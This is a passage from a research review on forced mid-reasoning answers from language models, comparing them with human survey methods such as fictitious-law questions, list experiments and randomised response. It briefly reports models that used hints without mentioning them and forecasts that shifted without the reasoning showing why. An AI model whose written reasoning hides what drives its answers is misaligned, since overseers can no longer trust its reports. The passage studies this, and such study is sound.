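Without a planted sentence, a correct forced answer usually predicted a correct final answer. Zhou and colleagues drew four continuations from each of the 379 points at which the same small model first gave a correct forced answer within 2,048 tokens, regardless of how the traces had ended. Continuing lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points (interval 2.2 to 5.2). All four continuations kept the correct answer at 348 of the points, and all four lost it at three.

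This is evidence that forced answers usually match the answer the reasoning later reaches. It is weaker evidence that the model had already settled on that answer, as with Datta and colleagues' unchanged trajectories. The 12 of the 379 points that came from traces that had originally ended wrong are more informative. New continuations from these points ended correct 47.9 percent of the time, compared with 98.0 percent from the others. The forced answers were equally correct in both groups, so they did not predict this difference.

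An earlier, more detailed test of the same twelve points ran eight continuations from each. From two of the points, both 512 tokens into the trace, none of the eight reached the correct answer. When the researchers sampled sixteen immediate answers at each of these two points, instead of taking the most probable one, 81 percent were correct at one point and 56 percent at the other. At least one of the two correct answers was therefore close to a toss-up, which a single forced answer can't show.

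Some of the final answers were also forced. If a trace reached the 4,096-token limit before the model had finished, the researchers forced an answer and counted it as final. In the eight-continuation test, this happened in 85 of 96 continuations from the twelve unstable points and in 28 of 96 from twelve comparable stable ones. Many of the recorded losses are therefore differences between two forced answers, both given before the model had finished working on the problem.

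The cap and early finishes also distort averages over many traces. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, the accuracy of forced answers rose by 8.5 points among traces that were still running. But average accuracy among unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points, because the traces that finished and dropped out of the average were mostly correct, and losing them lowered it by 16.8 points.

Both the insertion test and the test of 379 points used only the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Zhou and colleagues tested five other models with up to 8 billion parameters, all on math problems, and found that 1.9 to 3.4 percent of traces had a correct forced answer early on and a wrong one at the end. Larger models mostly resisted Garcia's false closing lines better, so an inserted correction may disturb the forced answers of the full DeepSeek-R1 much less than those of the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

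### With and without the forcing string

To force an answer, Zhou and colleagues close the reasoning and add "Final Answer:" and the opening of a box. To test whether the added text changes the answer, they cut 160 traces short, inserted only the end-of-thinking token, and let the model write up to 220 tokens. When the model gave an answer, it was the same as the forced answer in 81.6 percent of cases, and the two were both right or both wrong in 85.7 percent. They conclude that the added text matters little.

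The agreement rate behind that conclusion comes from only about 49 of the 160 prefixes, because the model gave no boxed answer in the other 69.4 percent. The researchers are more cautious in the appendix, where they acknowledge that the check puts no limit on the error at the rest. They think the model tended to resume its reasoning at those prefixes. But some of the replies may have been ordinary solutions that needed more than 220 tokens, since Koh and colleagues seldom saw this model write a second end-of-thinking token. Koh and colleagues had, however, stopped it at points where it already seemed confident.

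At these 111 prefixes, the model gave an answer only when it was given a box to fill, so it may well have constructed that answer because it was forced to give one.

### Counting where fresh continuations end

Fresh continuations avoid the forcing string, and Zhou and colleagues score them for correctness. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (Hou and Tang, 2026) uses them to find out when a trace becomes tied to one answer. In each of its puzzles, five items must take five different values, and a list of exclusions leaves four or six valid arrangements. Scoring for correctness therefore wouldn't show which valid arrangement a continuation reached.

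For 24 puzzles per model, they took one complete trace and cut it at 10, 20 and so on up to 90 percent of its length. From each cut they drew 16 continuations and recorded how many ended at the solution that the original trace had reached. They call this share commitment too, but it concerns the eventual answer, whereas Zhou and colleagues' commitment concerns the answer now. The table shows how far into the trace the median share first reached 90 percent:

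| Model | Puzzles with four solutions | Puzzles with six solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct | 50% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion parameters | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40% | 70% |

These settling points are rough, since each rests on 12 puzzles and cuts a tenth of the trace apart. They also differ from those of Datta and colleagues, which mark the last change in a forced answer. The share rose most clearly when the model first tried out an assignment, for example by writing "Suppose E4 = V2". From the cut before this moment to the cut after it, the share rose by 44 points in Qwen3-1.7B, 18 in Olmo and 11 in GPT-OSS. In these puzzles, a choice in the written text evidently helped decide the outcome, though the model may also have tried that assignment because it already preferred it.

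The share can be high before the model has an answer. Hou and Tang could often predict a model's favourite solution from the puzzle alone, by assuming that the model first fills the item with the fewest possible values and tries values in the order listed. On new puzzles, this rule predicted the most frequent solution 63 to 69 percent of the time, compared with about 21 percent for a random guess. But when the models had to answer without written reasoning, the proportion of valid solutions fell by 57 to 86 percentage points. So a model's solution may be predictable before it starts reasoning, even though the model can't yet state it.

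### Can the size of later changes test for belief?

The martingale property is also a standard for rational belief. Someone who is 70 percent sure of a claim shouldn't expect to be 80 percent sure after thinking about it, because she would then have reason to be surer already. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, apply this standard to language models. They take a model's belief in a claim before and after a step of reasoning and fit a straight line to many such pairs:

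b_after − b_before = β₀ + M × b_before + error.

The slope M is the Martingale Score. A score of zero means the earlier belief doesn't predict the change. With a score of 0.1, a claim that starts at 80 percent moves up 5 points more, on average, than one that starts at 30 percent. The researchers call a positive score belief entrenchment, because beliefs then tend to move further in the direction they already lean.

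This standard applies to belief in a fixed claim, not to the accuracy of the current answer. Suppose a person thinks a claim has a 50 percent chance of being true and will soon move to either 80 or 20 percent, with equal probability. Her average belief stays at 50 percent, but if her probabilities are accurate, her best guess goes from being right half the time to 80 percent of the time. So the positive drift that Zhou and colleagues found in most of their traces is not a sign of irrationality.

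He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether to accept conference papers. With chain-of-thought reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. In forecasting, predictions were less accurate in combinations with scores further from zero.

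The researchers obtained these figures by having a separate model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and assign a probability at each step, rather than by forcing answers. This resembles Boppana and colleagues' reading model, but the researchers prompted GPT-4o for its own estimate, as an "independent third-party observer", of how likely the claim is to be true, not for a judgment of what the other model is leaning toward. Strictly speaking, the score describes how GPT-4o's estimate changes as it reads, which may not show what the other model believes.

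That opinion could drift even if the reasoning model's belief stayed fixed. Suppose a model is 90 percent sure of a claim from the start and writes one supporting argument after another. A reader might go from 70 percent after the first argument to 80 after the second. For a claim that the model rejects from the start, the reader might go from 30 to 20. The slope is then (10 − (−10)) / (70 − 30) = 0.5. Performative reasoning would look like this from the outside.

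Hindsight could have a similar effect. GPT-4o received all the steps at once, though it was told to base each probability only on the current and earlier ones. If knowing the ending raises its first estimate to 60 percent in traces that end at 80, and lowers it to 40 in traces that end at 20, the earlier estimate will predict the later change even if the reasoning started out neutral. Random error in the estimates pushes the slope below zero, because an estimate that happens to be too high is usually followed by a lower one, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the positive scores.

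GPT-4o's ratings had correlations of 0.75 to 0.78 with those of three other models, 0.88 with those of a person who rated 20 problems, and 0.72 with those of another who rated 18. This agreement makes it less likely that the results come from a quirk of GPT-4o. But readers can agree about the impression a text gives without knowing what its writer believes, and the same ordering of steps may mislead all of them.

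All three negative chain-of-thought scores came from the paper decisions, under a prompt that told the model to argue only for its existing belief. If the score measured a tendency to strengthen existing beliefs, as the name "entrenchment" suggests, it should have been especially high there.

Even if we had perfect access to a model's beliefs, a positive score wouldn't prove that the model ignores contrary evidence. Suppose that claims it rates at 70 percent turn out true 90 percent of the time, and claims it rates at 30 percent only 10 percent of the time. Good reasoning would then tend to raise the first estimate and lower the second. An outsider who knew that the model's initial estimates were too cautious could predict these changes.

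He and colleagues use the word "belief" loosely, for what a model expresses in its output, and leave open whether it has beliefs as people do. Their score is suited to studying how a trace might sway a reader. It can't establish that the model held those beliefs, since constructed answers could pass or fail the test just as real opinions could. A model that gave every claim a probability of 50 percent at every step would never show any drift. Zhou and colleagues' model could also have briefly believed W even though W was badly out of line with where its own reasoning would lead, since beliefs can be irrational.

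## Forced opinions and indirect questions in human surveys

People also give answers they did not have before someone asked. Survey researchers have tested for this since the 1940s, partly by asking for opinions on things that don't exist. They have also devised indirect questions to infer what a group thinks without any individual having to say it openly. Experiments in psychology and economics have tested whether asking people a question during a task changes how they continue it.

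### Opinions about a law that doesn't exist

In 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati published a survey about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, a law they had made up. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reports that 33 percent of the survey's Cincinnati-area sample took a side on it. HuffPost reports that the share was between 20 and 40 percent in Bishop's later national surveys on fictitious or unknown laws.

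Respondents could say that they didn't know, but the interviewers did not suggest it. In one experiment, Bishop and colleagues added the option "haven't thought much about this issue", and the share with an opinion on the act fell from 24 to 4 percent. The same happens with real questions. When the General Social Survey of 1978 asked Americans to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, 4.7 percent said they didn't know, compared with 22.4 percent when the question included an explicit "don't know" option.

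Forced-answer experiments on models nearly always omit that option, although Boppana and colleagues gave it to their reading model. The effect that Bishop and colleagues found may not be the same size in models. They attributed the invented opinions partly to social pressure to answer, and people under that pressure can still decline, unlike a model limited to four answer letters.

Opinions on fictitious laws are not entirely random. Smith distinguishes three ways in which people arrive at them. Some mistake the fictitious law for a real one, some pick an answer blindly to hide their ignorance, and some guess from the name what the law is about. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked about the Monetary Control Act, a real law so obscure that hardly anyone could have known it. Many respondents seem to have supported the act because they favored fighting inflation and inferred from the name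 that the act would do so. In fact, it regulated banks. These respondents already had a real opinion about inflation, but they formed their opinion about the act when the interviewer asked.

An online poll by HuffPost and the polling company YouGov showed how orderly such answers can be. When 334 Americans read that "some people" wanted to repeal the Public Affairs Act, 15 percent gave an opinion and the rest chose "unsure". Two other groups, each of more than 600 people, read that a particular politician or party wanted to repeal it:

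| Who wanted to repeal the act, according to the question | Democrats who disagreed | Republicans who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| President Obama | 3% | 39% |
| The Republicans in Congress | 28% | 4% |

YouGov repeated the experiment in Britain. Jones reports in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* that 9 percent wanted to repeal the act and another 9 percent wanted to keep it.

None of these people can have had an opinion on the act before the poll. Yet you could have predicted the direction of a respondent's answer fairly well from her party, and she would probably have given a similar answer a week later. So if a model's forced answer follows the content of the question or agrees with its other answers, that is weak evidence that the model held that view before the interruption. *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions* found the same dependence on wording with a real law, the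 USA Patriot Act, which the American public knew little about. Small changes to the question greatly changed the opinions people reported, because they searched it for cues.

A fictitious question would also make a useful control for forced answers. Researchers could take the problem about the coat, leave out its original price, and force an answer after every sentence of the model's reasoning. The question then has no answer, so any letter the model keeps giving must come from the format, a default, or a guess at the missing number. If its answers settled as early on such problems as on ordinary ones, early settling would be poor evidence that the model had decided early.

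However, adding a "don't know" option doesn't cleanly separate people with opinions from people without them. In the American election survey of 1956, interviewers could record "no opinion" separately from "not sure, it depends". Smith calculates that 60.5 percent of the respondents who took no side had no opinion and 34.2 percent were ambivalent, with the remainder unclear. A model that chose "not yet determined" might also have no basis for an answer, or it might be undecided between B and C. The probabilities of the other options could help distinguish these cases, since a model undecided between B and C should give those two higher probabilities than A and D.

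### Stable attitudes, coin flips and passing thoughts

Even on real issues, people often contradict their earlier answers. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) presents data on Americans who answered the same questions in January and June 1980. On relations with Russia and on government services, only 45 to 55 percent gave the same answer both times, and about 30 percent would have done so by chance. Political scientists have explained this instability in three ways, and each corresponds to a way of interpreting forced answers.

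Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people have no opinion on an issue and choose an answer almost at random. In interviews from 1956, 1958 and 1960, he found that answers four years apart agreed about as well as answers two years apart, which would be surprising if people had gradually changed their minds. Converse therefore divided respondents into one group with fixed opinions and another that in effect answered at random at each interview. This model fitted one question, about the government's role in electric power and housing, almost perfectly.

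Christopher Achen and others replied that most people do have stable attitudes, and that vague questions measure them badly. The two explanations are surprisingly hard to tell apart. Suppose that 40 percent of respondents have a fixed opinion on a yes-or-no question and 60 percent toss a coin each time. Between two interviews, 30 percent will change sides. Now suppose instead that everyone has a fixed opinion, but that each answer has only an 81.6 percent chance of expressing it correctly. The share who change sides is then

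2 × 0.816 × 0.184 ≈ 0.30,

the same as before. A third interview doesn't help. Of the people who gave the same answer twice, 79 percent will repeat it on either account, and of those who switched, half will keep their second answer. The reason is that among three yes-or-no answers, either no pair disagrees or exactly two pairs do. The share who never change therefore follows from the rate of switching alone. More interviews would separate the two accounts. After ten, about 40 percent of respondents would never have changed sides if Converse were right, compared with 13 percent if everyone had a fixed opinion and the questions were at fault.

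Zaller and Feldman reject both views. They complain that "measurement error", which makes up half or more of the variation in typical answers, is little more than a name for unexplained variation. On their account, most people hold a mix of reasons for and against a policy, or "considerations". When asked, a person recalls some of these, especially any that the questionnaire or recent events have made prominent, and chooses an answer based on them.

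Take a person with three considerations in favour of higher defence spending and two against, and suppose that one of the five comes to mind at random. She will support higher spending 60 percent of the time, and will give the same answer in two interviews with a probability of

0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.

Her mix of considerations is stable, but she has no settled opinion for her answers to express. Zaller and Feldman give the real example of Vincent Sartori, whom the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild had interviewed at length. He thought most rich people didn't deserve their wealth, but he was also angry at people who cheated on welfare, so he couldn't decide whether the government should guarantee everyone an income.

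This account also explains why the order of questions matters. In a Cold War experiment, 37 percent of Americans were willing to admit communist reporters to the United States, but the figure was 73 percent when interviewers first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters. The first question presumably made people think about fairness. It would not have changed the answers of people who were flipping a coin, or of people who were reporting a fixed opinion with some random error.

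Zaller later acknowledged that the model he developed from this theory leaves out some attitudes that are harder to shape. Smith had concluded in an earlier review that opinions lie on a continuum from nonexistent, through weak and changeable, to firm. Both points suggest that each of the three explanations may be right about some people and some issues.

How researchers should handle noise in forced answers depends on which of these accounts is right. If a model has a stable belief and the forced answer measures it with error, smoothing a trajectory or averaging over several stop signals should bring researchers closer to that belief. Datta and colleagues' smoothing makes sense on this assumption. If the model has no leaning yet, averaging produces a precise estimate of its default letter. If it builds each answer from whatever is prominent in the text, averaging shows the balance of that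 material, which may be informative but isn't a belief. Garcia's finding that Qwen2.5-7B follows a false answer far more often at the end of a text than in the middle fits this last possibility best, at least for that model.

The analogy is imperfect because most forced-answer experiments use problems with a correct answer that can be calculated, and Sartori's question had no such answer. A model halfway through a sum has some of the numbers it needs but not others, which is different from being drawn to two conflicting answers.

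### Letting people hide their answers

Some survey respondents have an opinion but don't want to reveal it. According to *Sensitive Questions* (Imai, 2015), they may give the socially acceptable answer or not answer at all. Indirect questions are designed to let them answer truthfully without the interviewer learning what any one of them has done or believes.

In a list experiment, the researcher splits respondents into two groups at random. One group sees, say, four harmless statements and has to report only how many are true. The other group sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I have accepted a bribe". If the first group reports 1.90 true statements on average and the second 2.20, the estimated share who have accepted a bribe is

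2.20 − 1.90 = 0.30,

or 30 percent. The calculation assumes that the fifth statement doesn't change how people count the other four, and that they include it honestly. Somebody for whom all five are true has no protection, because a count of five gives her away, so researchers choose harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person.

The basic method yields a figure for the whole group but doesn't identify who took the bribe. *Sensitive Questions, Truthful Answers* proposes a revised procedure for relating the sensitive answer to several respondent characteristics at once.

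Hiding the answers makes the estimate less precise. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of one and each group has 500 people, the 95 percent interval around the 30 percent runs from about 18 to 42. Asking the same 1,000 people directly would give an interval of about three points either way. So a list experiment is worthwhile only if many people would lie when asked directly. With these figures, if 10 percent of all respondents would conceal a bribe, the list experiment needs about 380 respondents to have a smaller average squared error than the direct question. If 5 percent would, it needs about 1,500, and if 2 percent would, about 9,500.

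*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor, 2020) pooled three decades of list experiments and compared them with direct questions to estimate how much people conceal. The bias in direct answers was typically smaller than 10 percentage points, and in some areas close to zero. In those areas, a list experiment of ordinary size is likely to be further from the truth than a direct question because its estimate is noisier.

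Randomised response, which Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, hides the answer behind a game of chance. The respondent spins a spinner that only she can see. With probability p it selects the statement "I belong to group A", and otherwise the statement "I do not belong to group A". She says whether the selected statement is true, but not which one it was. If π is the share of people in group A, the expected share of "yes" answers is

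λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π).

Solving for π gives Warner's estimator:

π̂ = (λ̂ + p − 1) / (2p − 1),

where λ̂ is the share of "yes" answers in the survey. Suppose p is 0.7 and 40 percent of respondents say yes. The estimate is then (0.4 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.4 = 0.25, so a quarter of them belong to group A. Values of p near one give little protection. At p = 0.5, the answers contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

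Dividing by 2p − 1 also magnifies errors. With p = 0.7, any error in the share of "yes" answers becomes 2.5 times as large in the estimate. That includes the errors of respondents who misunderstand the game. If a share r of them answer at random, the expected estimate becomes

(1 − r)π + r/2.

If nobody belongs to group A but 10 percent of respondents answer at random, the survey will report that 5 percent belong to it. Researchers often take a higher estimate of a shameful behaviour as a sign that people answered more honestly, so they could easily mistake this error for success.

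### Checking against a real vote

A secret ballot offers a rare chance to check such methods, because the total is public even though individual votes are not. *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions* (Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, 2015) used Mississippi's 2011 anti-abortion referendum. Voters rejected the proposal by about 58 to 42 percent, but in such a conservative state some might not want to admit they voted against it.

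Rosenfeld and colleagues compared a direct question with a list experiment, randomised response and an endorsement experiment. In an endorsement experiment, everyone rates a person or policy, but only half the respondents learn that it is connected to the sensitive issue. The difference between the two groups' ratings indicates how respondents feel about that issue. The researchers found that the direct question clearly underestimated the votes against the proposal. According to a summary on PoliSciData, a website about political data analysis, the indirect methods came closer to the official result, and the endorsement experiment and randomised response had the least bias.

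This is good evidence that indirect questions can reduce concealment, but a survey can get the total right while misclassifying individuals. Suppose that 250 of 1,000 people have cheated on their taxes. If 50 of them deny it and 50 people who haven't cheated appear to admit it, the estimate is still 25 percent, although the survey has misclassified 100 people.

Hoeglinger, Diekmann and Jann (2014), in *Do RRT and the Crosswise Model Produce Valid Measurements of Sensitive Items?*, examined the validity of randomised response and of a variant called the crosswise model, in which the respondent gets a sensitive question and a harmless one and says only whether her two answers are the same. In *More Is Not Always Better* (2018), Hoeglinger and Jann tested validity at the individual level. They had 6,505 people play online dice games in which it was possible to cheat, and compared what the players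 said about cheating with what they had done. None of the indirect methods did better than a direct question. The crosswise model identified more of the cheaters, but it also wrongly counted many honest players as cheaters. An earlier study that checked only whether the estimate of cheating went up would have counted this as an improvement.

The two validation studies don't contradict each other, because they used different populations, different sensitive acts and, in part, different versions of randomised response. Online players may also have been less careful with the instructions than voters were. Together, the studies show that asking a question indirectly doesn't guarantee accurate answers.

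A list experiment would help with a language model only if the model had an answer and was withholding it. The models Chen and colleagues tested, which used hints without mentioning them, may come close to this. In the coat example, a model that hasn't yet subtracted 36 from 180 has no answer of 144 to withhold. Asking it how many of five statements are true would only make it construct a count instead of a letter. The same limit applies to people. If researchers put "Congress should repeal the Public Affairs Act" on a list, some respondents would count it even though the act is fictitious, and the difference in means would look like the share of people who secretly support repeal.

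Another problem with using randomised response on models is that it depends on a spinner the interviewer can't see, whereas a researcher who runs an open model can read every token and activation. More importantly, Rosenfeld and colleagues could check what people said against the official result of the referendum, which was held before the survey, but nobody has a comparable record of what a model believes halfway through its reasoning.

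### Asking people while they work

Psychologists often have people say their thoughts aloud as they solve a problem. If talking changed the thinking, the method would not show how people think in silence. In *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (2011), Mark Fox, Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Each study compared people who talked during a task with people who worked silently. Thinking aloud had no detectable effect on how well people did, with an average correlation of −0.03. People asked to describe or explain their thoughts did better than the silent group. All the procedures tended to slow people down.

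So whether a request changes the task depends on whether it makes people produce something they would not otherwise have thought about. Demanding a current answer halfway through a problem seems closer to asking for an explanation than to having someone think aloud, since the person may not have had one yet. But Fox and colleagues' result doesn't directly establish this, and an unchanged score doesn't show that the spoken thoughts were complete or correct.

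A reasoning trace also differs from a person's spoken commentary because, for some problems, the text is part of how the model gets its answer. The silent group could do the tasks without talking, but the Qwen3-4B model in Datta and colleagues' study failed at many numerical problems without written reasoning.

Economists have found that asking people for their beliefs can change what they do next. Many of their experiments use a game in which each player decides how much to put into a common pot. In a typical version, every euro in the pot pays 50 cents to each of four players, so the group receives two euros but the contributor loses 50 cents. In *Thinking Like a Game Theorist* (2000), Rachel Croson asked some players to predict the others' contributions before choosing their own. They contributed less than players who had made no prediction, apparently because thinking about the others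 made them more aware that they could benefit from the pot without paying into it.

Researchers often pay people for accurate predictions, which gives cautious players a reason to misreport their beliefs. For example, a player's choice might earn her 10 euros if her partner cooperates and nothing if he doesn't, while correctly predicting what he will do earns her another 10 euros. She can guarantee herself 10 euros by predicting that he won't cooperate, so she may do this even if she expects him to. In *Belief Elicitation in Experiments* (2010), Mariana Blanco and colleagues compared the usual arrangement with one that prevented such hedging by paying for either the choice or the prediction, but not both. They found that hedging wasn't a major problem unless the opportunity was very obvious. When it was, many players hedged, and some also changed their own play because they expected others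 to hedge.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, cite both experiments as evidence that asking people for their beliefs can change how they act afterwards. They avoid this in language models by asking for the probability and the decision in separate contexts, so that neither reply can affect the other. Forced answers on separate branches avoid Croson's effect for the same reason. Hedging would in any case require a payment that influenced the model.

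Separate branches rule out reactivity, but not constructed answers. If Croson had been able to ask each player for a prediction and then return her to the moment before the question, the prediction could not have changed her contribution, though she might still have made the prediction up on the spot.

### When a model's earlier answer stays in view

Reactivity is still possible when an answer stays in the context. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026), a November study of 22 open-weight models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters, measured how a model's answer to one question affects its answer to the next. In most of the experiments, the models were told to reply as a randomly selected adult would in a short opinion survey.

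Armstrong wrote yes-or-no questions about 120 subjects, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?", and paired them in both orders. In each conversation, Armstrong inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's reply to the first question and then asked the second. Nothing in the prompt asked the model to be consistent. The measure of influence is the coupling

κ = ℓ(after Yes) − ℓ(after No),

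where ℓ is the natural logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no" on the second question. If the model says yes to the second question with a probability of 60 percent after a first "Yes" and 40 percent after a first "No", κ is 0.41 − (−0.41), or about 0.81. A negative value means that a first "Yes" makes a second "yes" less likely. The two conversations differ in a single token, so that token must be the source of any difference.

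In 21 of the models, it changed the probability of a second "yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points. The direction of the change varied a good deal:

| Model | Average change in the probability of "yes", in points | Pairs in which the second answer moved toward the first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 71 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17 | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 6 | 36% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 56% |
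| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 47% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 17 | 12% |

Some of this influence may be reasonable, because somebody who has said that chess is a sport has some reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. But consistency can't be the whole explanation. When Armstrong told Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to act as a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent, the share of pairs in which the second answer moved toward the first rose from 12 to 81 percent, even though the questions and the logical relations between them were the same.

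Armstrong then looked for the effect in the activations. For each question, Armstrong took the difference between the activations at an inserted "Yes" and at an inserted "No", and called it the question's commitment direction. These directions shared a large component. Removing that component from a range of layers left at most 17 percent of the influence in any model, whereas removing a random direction left most of it. In some models, however, the shared component seems to be partly a general tendency to say yes or no. When Armstrong removed it from every token except the first in two small Qwen3 models, only 60 and 66 percent of their answers to single questions stayed on the same side, even though the models had no earlier answer to be committed to.

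The study confirms that an answer left in the context can change later ones, but it doesn't measure the effect of being asked the first question. In the experiment with the reporters, only one group heard an extra question. Armstrong's models were always given a first question and an answer to it, and only the content of the answer differed. If merely having replied made a model more cautious about the next question, the effect would be the same after "Yes" and "No" and would cancel out of κ. The answers were also inserted regardless of what the model would have said. Half of them must have contradicted its preferred answer, and a model may treat those replies differently from ones it would have given.

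Armstrong's models also answered immediately, because the study switched off the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode. A model that keeps reasoning can correct an earlier answer, and Zhou and colleagues' model usually recovered from a planted false correction. But that model was small and was solving mathematics problems, where it could check the number, so opinions and predictions might be easier to sway.

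To measure reactivity in a reasoning model, researchers would have to continue each trace from the same prefix in three ways: with no interruption, with the model's own forced answer left in the text, and with a neutral remark of similar length. If the model finishes with the forced answer more often when that answer is left in the text than in the other two conditions, stating the answer has made the model more likely to settle on it. The comparison should include prefixes where the forced answer is wrong, because when it is right, most continuations would reach it anyway.

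## Stated probabilities tested against forecasts and decisions

A forced answer shows which option a model picks but not how sure it is. Researchers often ask for the model's confidence too, usually as a percentage. They can then check whether that percentage matches how often the model is right, and whether the model acts on it.

### Forecasts with and without reasoning

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, from July 2026, examines EF-8B and the larger EF-32B, two models that the company Eternis trained to forecast news events. Their training questions came from OpenForesight, which has about 52,000 for training. Most prompts contain up to five news articles, and the model answers with a short phrase and a probability that its answer is right. One question asks where a rapper charged with a terror offence will have his first court hearing, and the correct answer is Westminster Magistrates'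 Court. The researchers tested EF-32B on 302 other OpenForesight questions and on two sets from Al Jazeera, with 491 questions from late 2025 and 330 from early 2026. An AI research agent ran the experiments with human feedback, and the researchers reviewed the results.

The prompt offers the model a reward of −(1 − p)² if its answer is correct and −1 − p² if it is wrong, where p is the stated probability. This adds a fixed penalty for wrong answers to the payment scheme that Herrmann and Levinstein discussed, and an honest report still earns the most on average. Developers can't pay a model, but they can train it on such a score. It may then state accurate probabilities because it has learned which kinds of question it tends to get right.

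To get a forecast without reasoning, the researchers added an empty reasoning block after the prompt, followed by the opening of an answer. This is probably less disruptive than a stop signal in the middle of reasoning, because Eternis built EF-8B from Qwen3-8B, and Qwen3 models use an empty block like this when a user turns reasoning off. The researchers collected ten replies with reasoning and ten without for each question. They didn't interrupt any reasoning, so the forced forecast corresponds to A₀, the first point in an answer trajectory.

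The forced answer matched the most common reasoned answer 67 percent of the time on the 302 test questions, 64 percent on the Al Jazeera questions for late 2025, and 56 percent on those for early 2026. Reasoning improved accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on the test questions and by less on the other two sets. The researchers conclude that the forecast is largely fixed before the model reasons.

As on Humanity's Last Exam, correct answers can't fully explain this agreement. Without reasoning, the model got only about a third of the test questions right, so on roughly another third it must have given the same wrong answer both times, which is unlikely by chance with free-form answers. But the model read the same articles both times, so it could have wrongly guessed the same prominent name twice without the first guess influencing the reasoning.

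The mismatches are also hard to attribute to reasoning, because reasoned answers vary from run to run. Even at the lowest randomness the researchers tried, only 66 percent of EF-8B's reasoned answers matched its most common answer to the question. Some of EF-32B's mismatches may therefore be ordinary variation between runs.

Reasoning made the model favour its leading answer more strongly on 67 percent of questions (a different figure from the 67 percent of matching answers). When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4 percent of the time and ended at the same wrong answer 72 percent of the time. Usually the model gave the correct answer no noticeable probability.

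The researchers also used entropy to measure how widely the model spread its probability over candidate answers before reasoning, as Wan and colleagues did for direct answers. They then divided the test questions into thirds by entropy. Reasoning raised accuracy from 54 to 56 percent in the lowest third, from 35 to 39 percent in the middle third, and from 9 to 13 percent in the highest. The gain was four points in both the middle and highest thirds, although the researchers say that reasoning helps only in the middle third. These figures imply an average gain of about three points instead of 1.9, so the two analyses probably measured accuracy differently.

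### Confidence that barely depends on reasoning

EF-32B stated much the same confidence whether or not it had reasoned. The rank correlation between its average confidence with and without reasoning was 0.90 on the test questions, 0.87 on the late 2025 set and 0.78 on the early 2026 set. Reasoning didn't systematically raise or lower its confidence.

The model may still use its reasoning when it judges its chances. If reasoning improves accuracy by only two or three points, a well-calibrated model should state nearly the same probability both times. But the finding suggests that the stated probability depends more on the question than on the particular answer, since the forced answer differed from the usual reasoned one on a third of the questions. The researchers found the same when they tried to predict which questions need reasoning. A rule based on the spread of forced answers saved 30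 to 47 percent of the generated tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy. A rule based on stated confidence helped little, because confidence tracked how hard the question was rather than whether reasoning would change the answer.

The results for EF-8B give mixed support to the suggestion in the study's title that the models know more than they state. Forecasts to which EF-8B gave a probability of about 93 percent came true 70 percent of the time, and those at about 75 percent came true 44 percent of the time. A probe trained to predict whether a forecast would be correct was much better calibrated, but it was no better at telling correct forecasts from wrong ones (its AUC was 0.756, compared with 0.758 for the stated probabilities). On questions like these, replacing 93 with 70 and 75 with 44 would remove most of the calibration error without access to the model's internals. The probe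 had a clearer advantage on Al Jazeera questions, where the AUC of the stated probabilities fell to 0.587.

### Would the same hold in mathematics?

When a question asks where a court hearing will take place, the model can usually find the answer without much reasoning if the articles name the court, and reasoning can't supply the missing fact if they don't. EF-8B was right 86 to 94 percent of the time when the articles contained the answer and 26 to 33 percent of the time when they didn't. In mathematics, the question normally contains everything needed, and the model reasons from it to the answer. In Datta and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B lost 60 percentage points of accuracy on numerical problems when it had to answer without reasoning, so the finding that answers are mostly fixed in advance doesn't carry over to problems like those.

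The result for confidence shouldn't carry over either, if the model is well calibrated. A student who sees a quadratic equation may be 95 percent sure that she can solve it but have no idea yet what the roots are. If she had to guess them immediately, she should give her guess a very low probability. In Zhou and colleagues' terms, her current answer has a low chance of being correct and her eventual answer has a high one. A model that stated 95 percent for both its forced guess and its worked solution would probably be reporting how often it solves such problems, not its confidence in the answer it had just given.

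In a mathematics experiment, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* trained probes to predict whether a solution was correct, using activations from just before the model wrote its final answer. On 580 attempts at competition problems, the probe for Qwen3-8B had an AUC of 0.894, compared with 0.752 for a measure based on the model's token probabilities. The experiment doesn't show how confident the model was at the start, because the model had finished reasoning by the time the activations were taken and no answers were forced.

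### Shifts that the reasoning did not mention

The study also reports 119 cases in which EF-8B's forecast changed but its reasoning gave no sign of why. Of these, 107 came from a test in which the researchers removed each news article in turn from the prompts for 354 questions, which gave 1,303 comparisons. They averaged the stated probability over three replies per prompt. The average moved by more than five percentage points in 460 comparisons. In 107 of these, or 23 percent, the reasoning differed from the original no more than repeated runs of the same prompt differed from one another.

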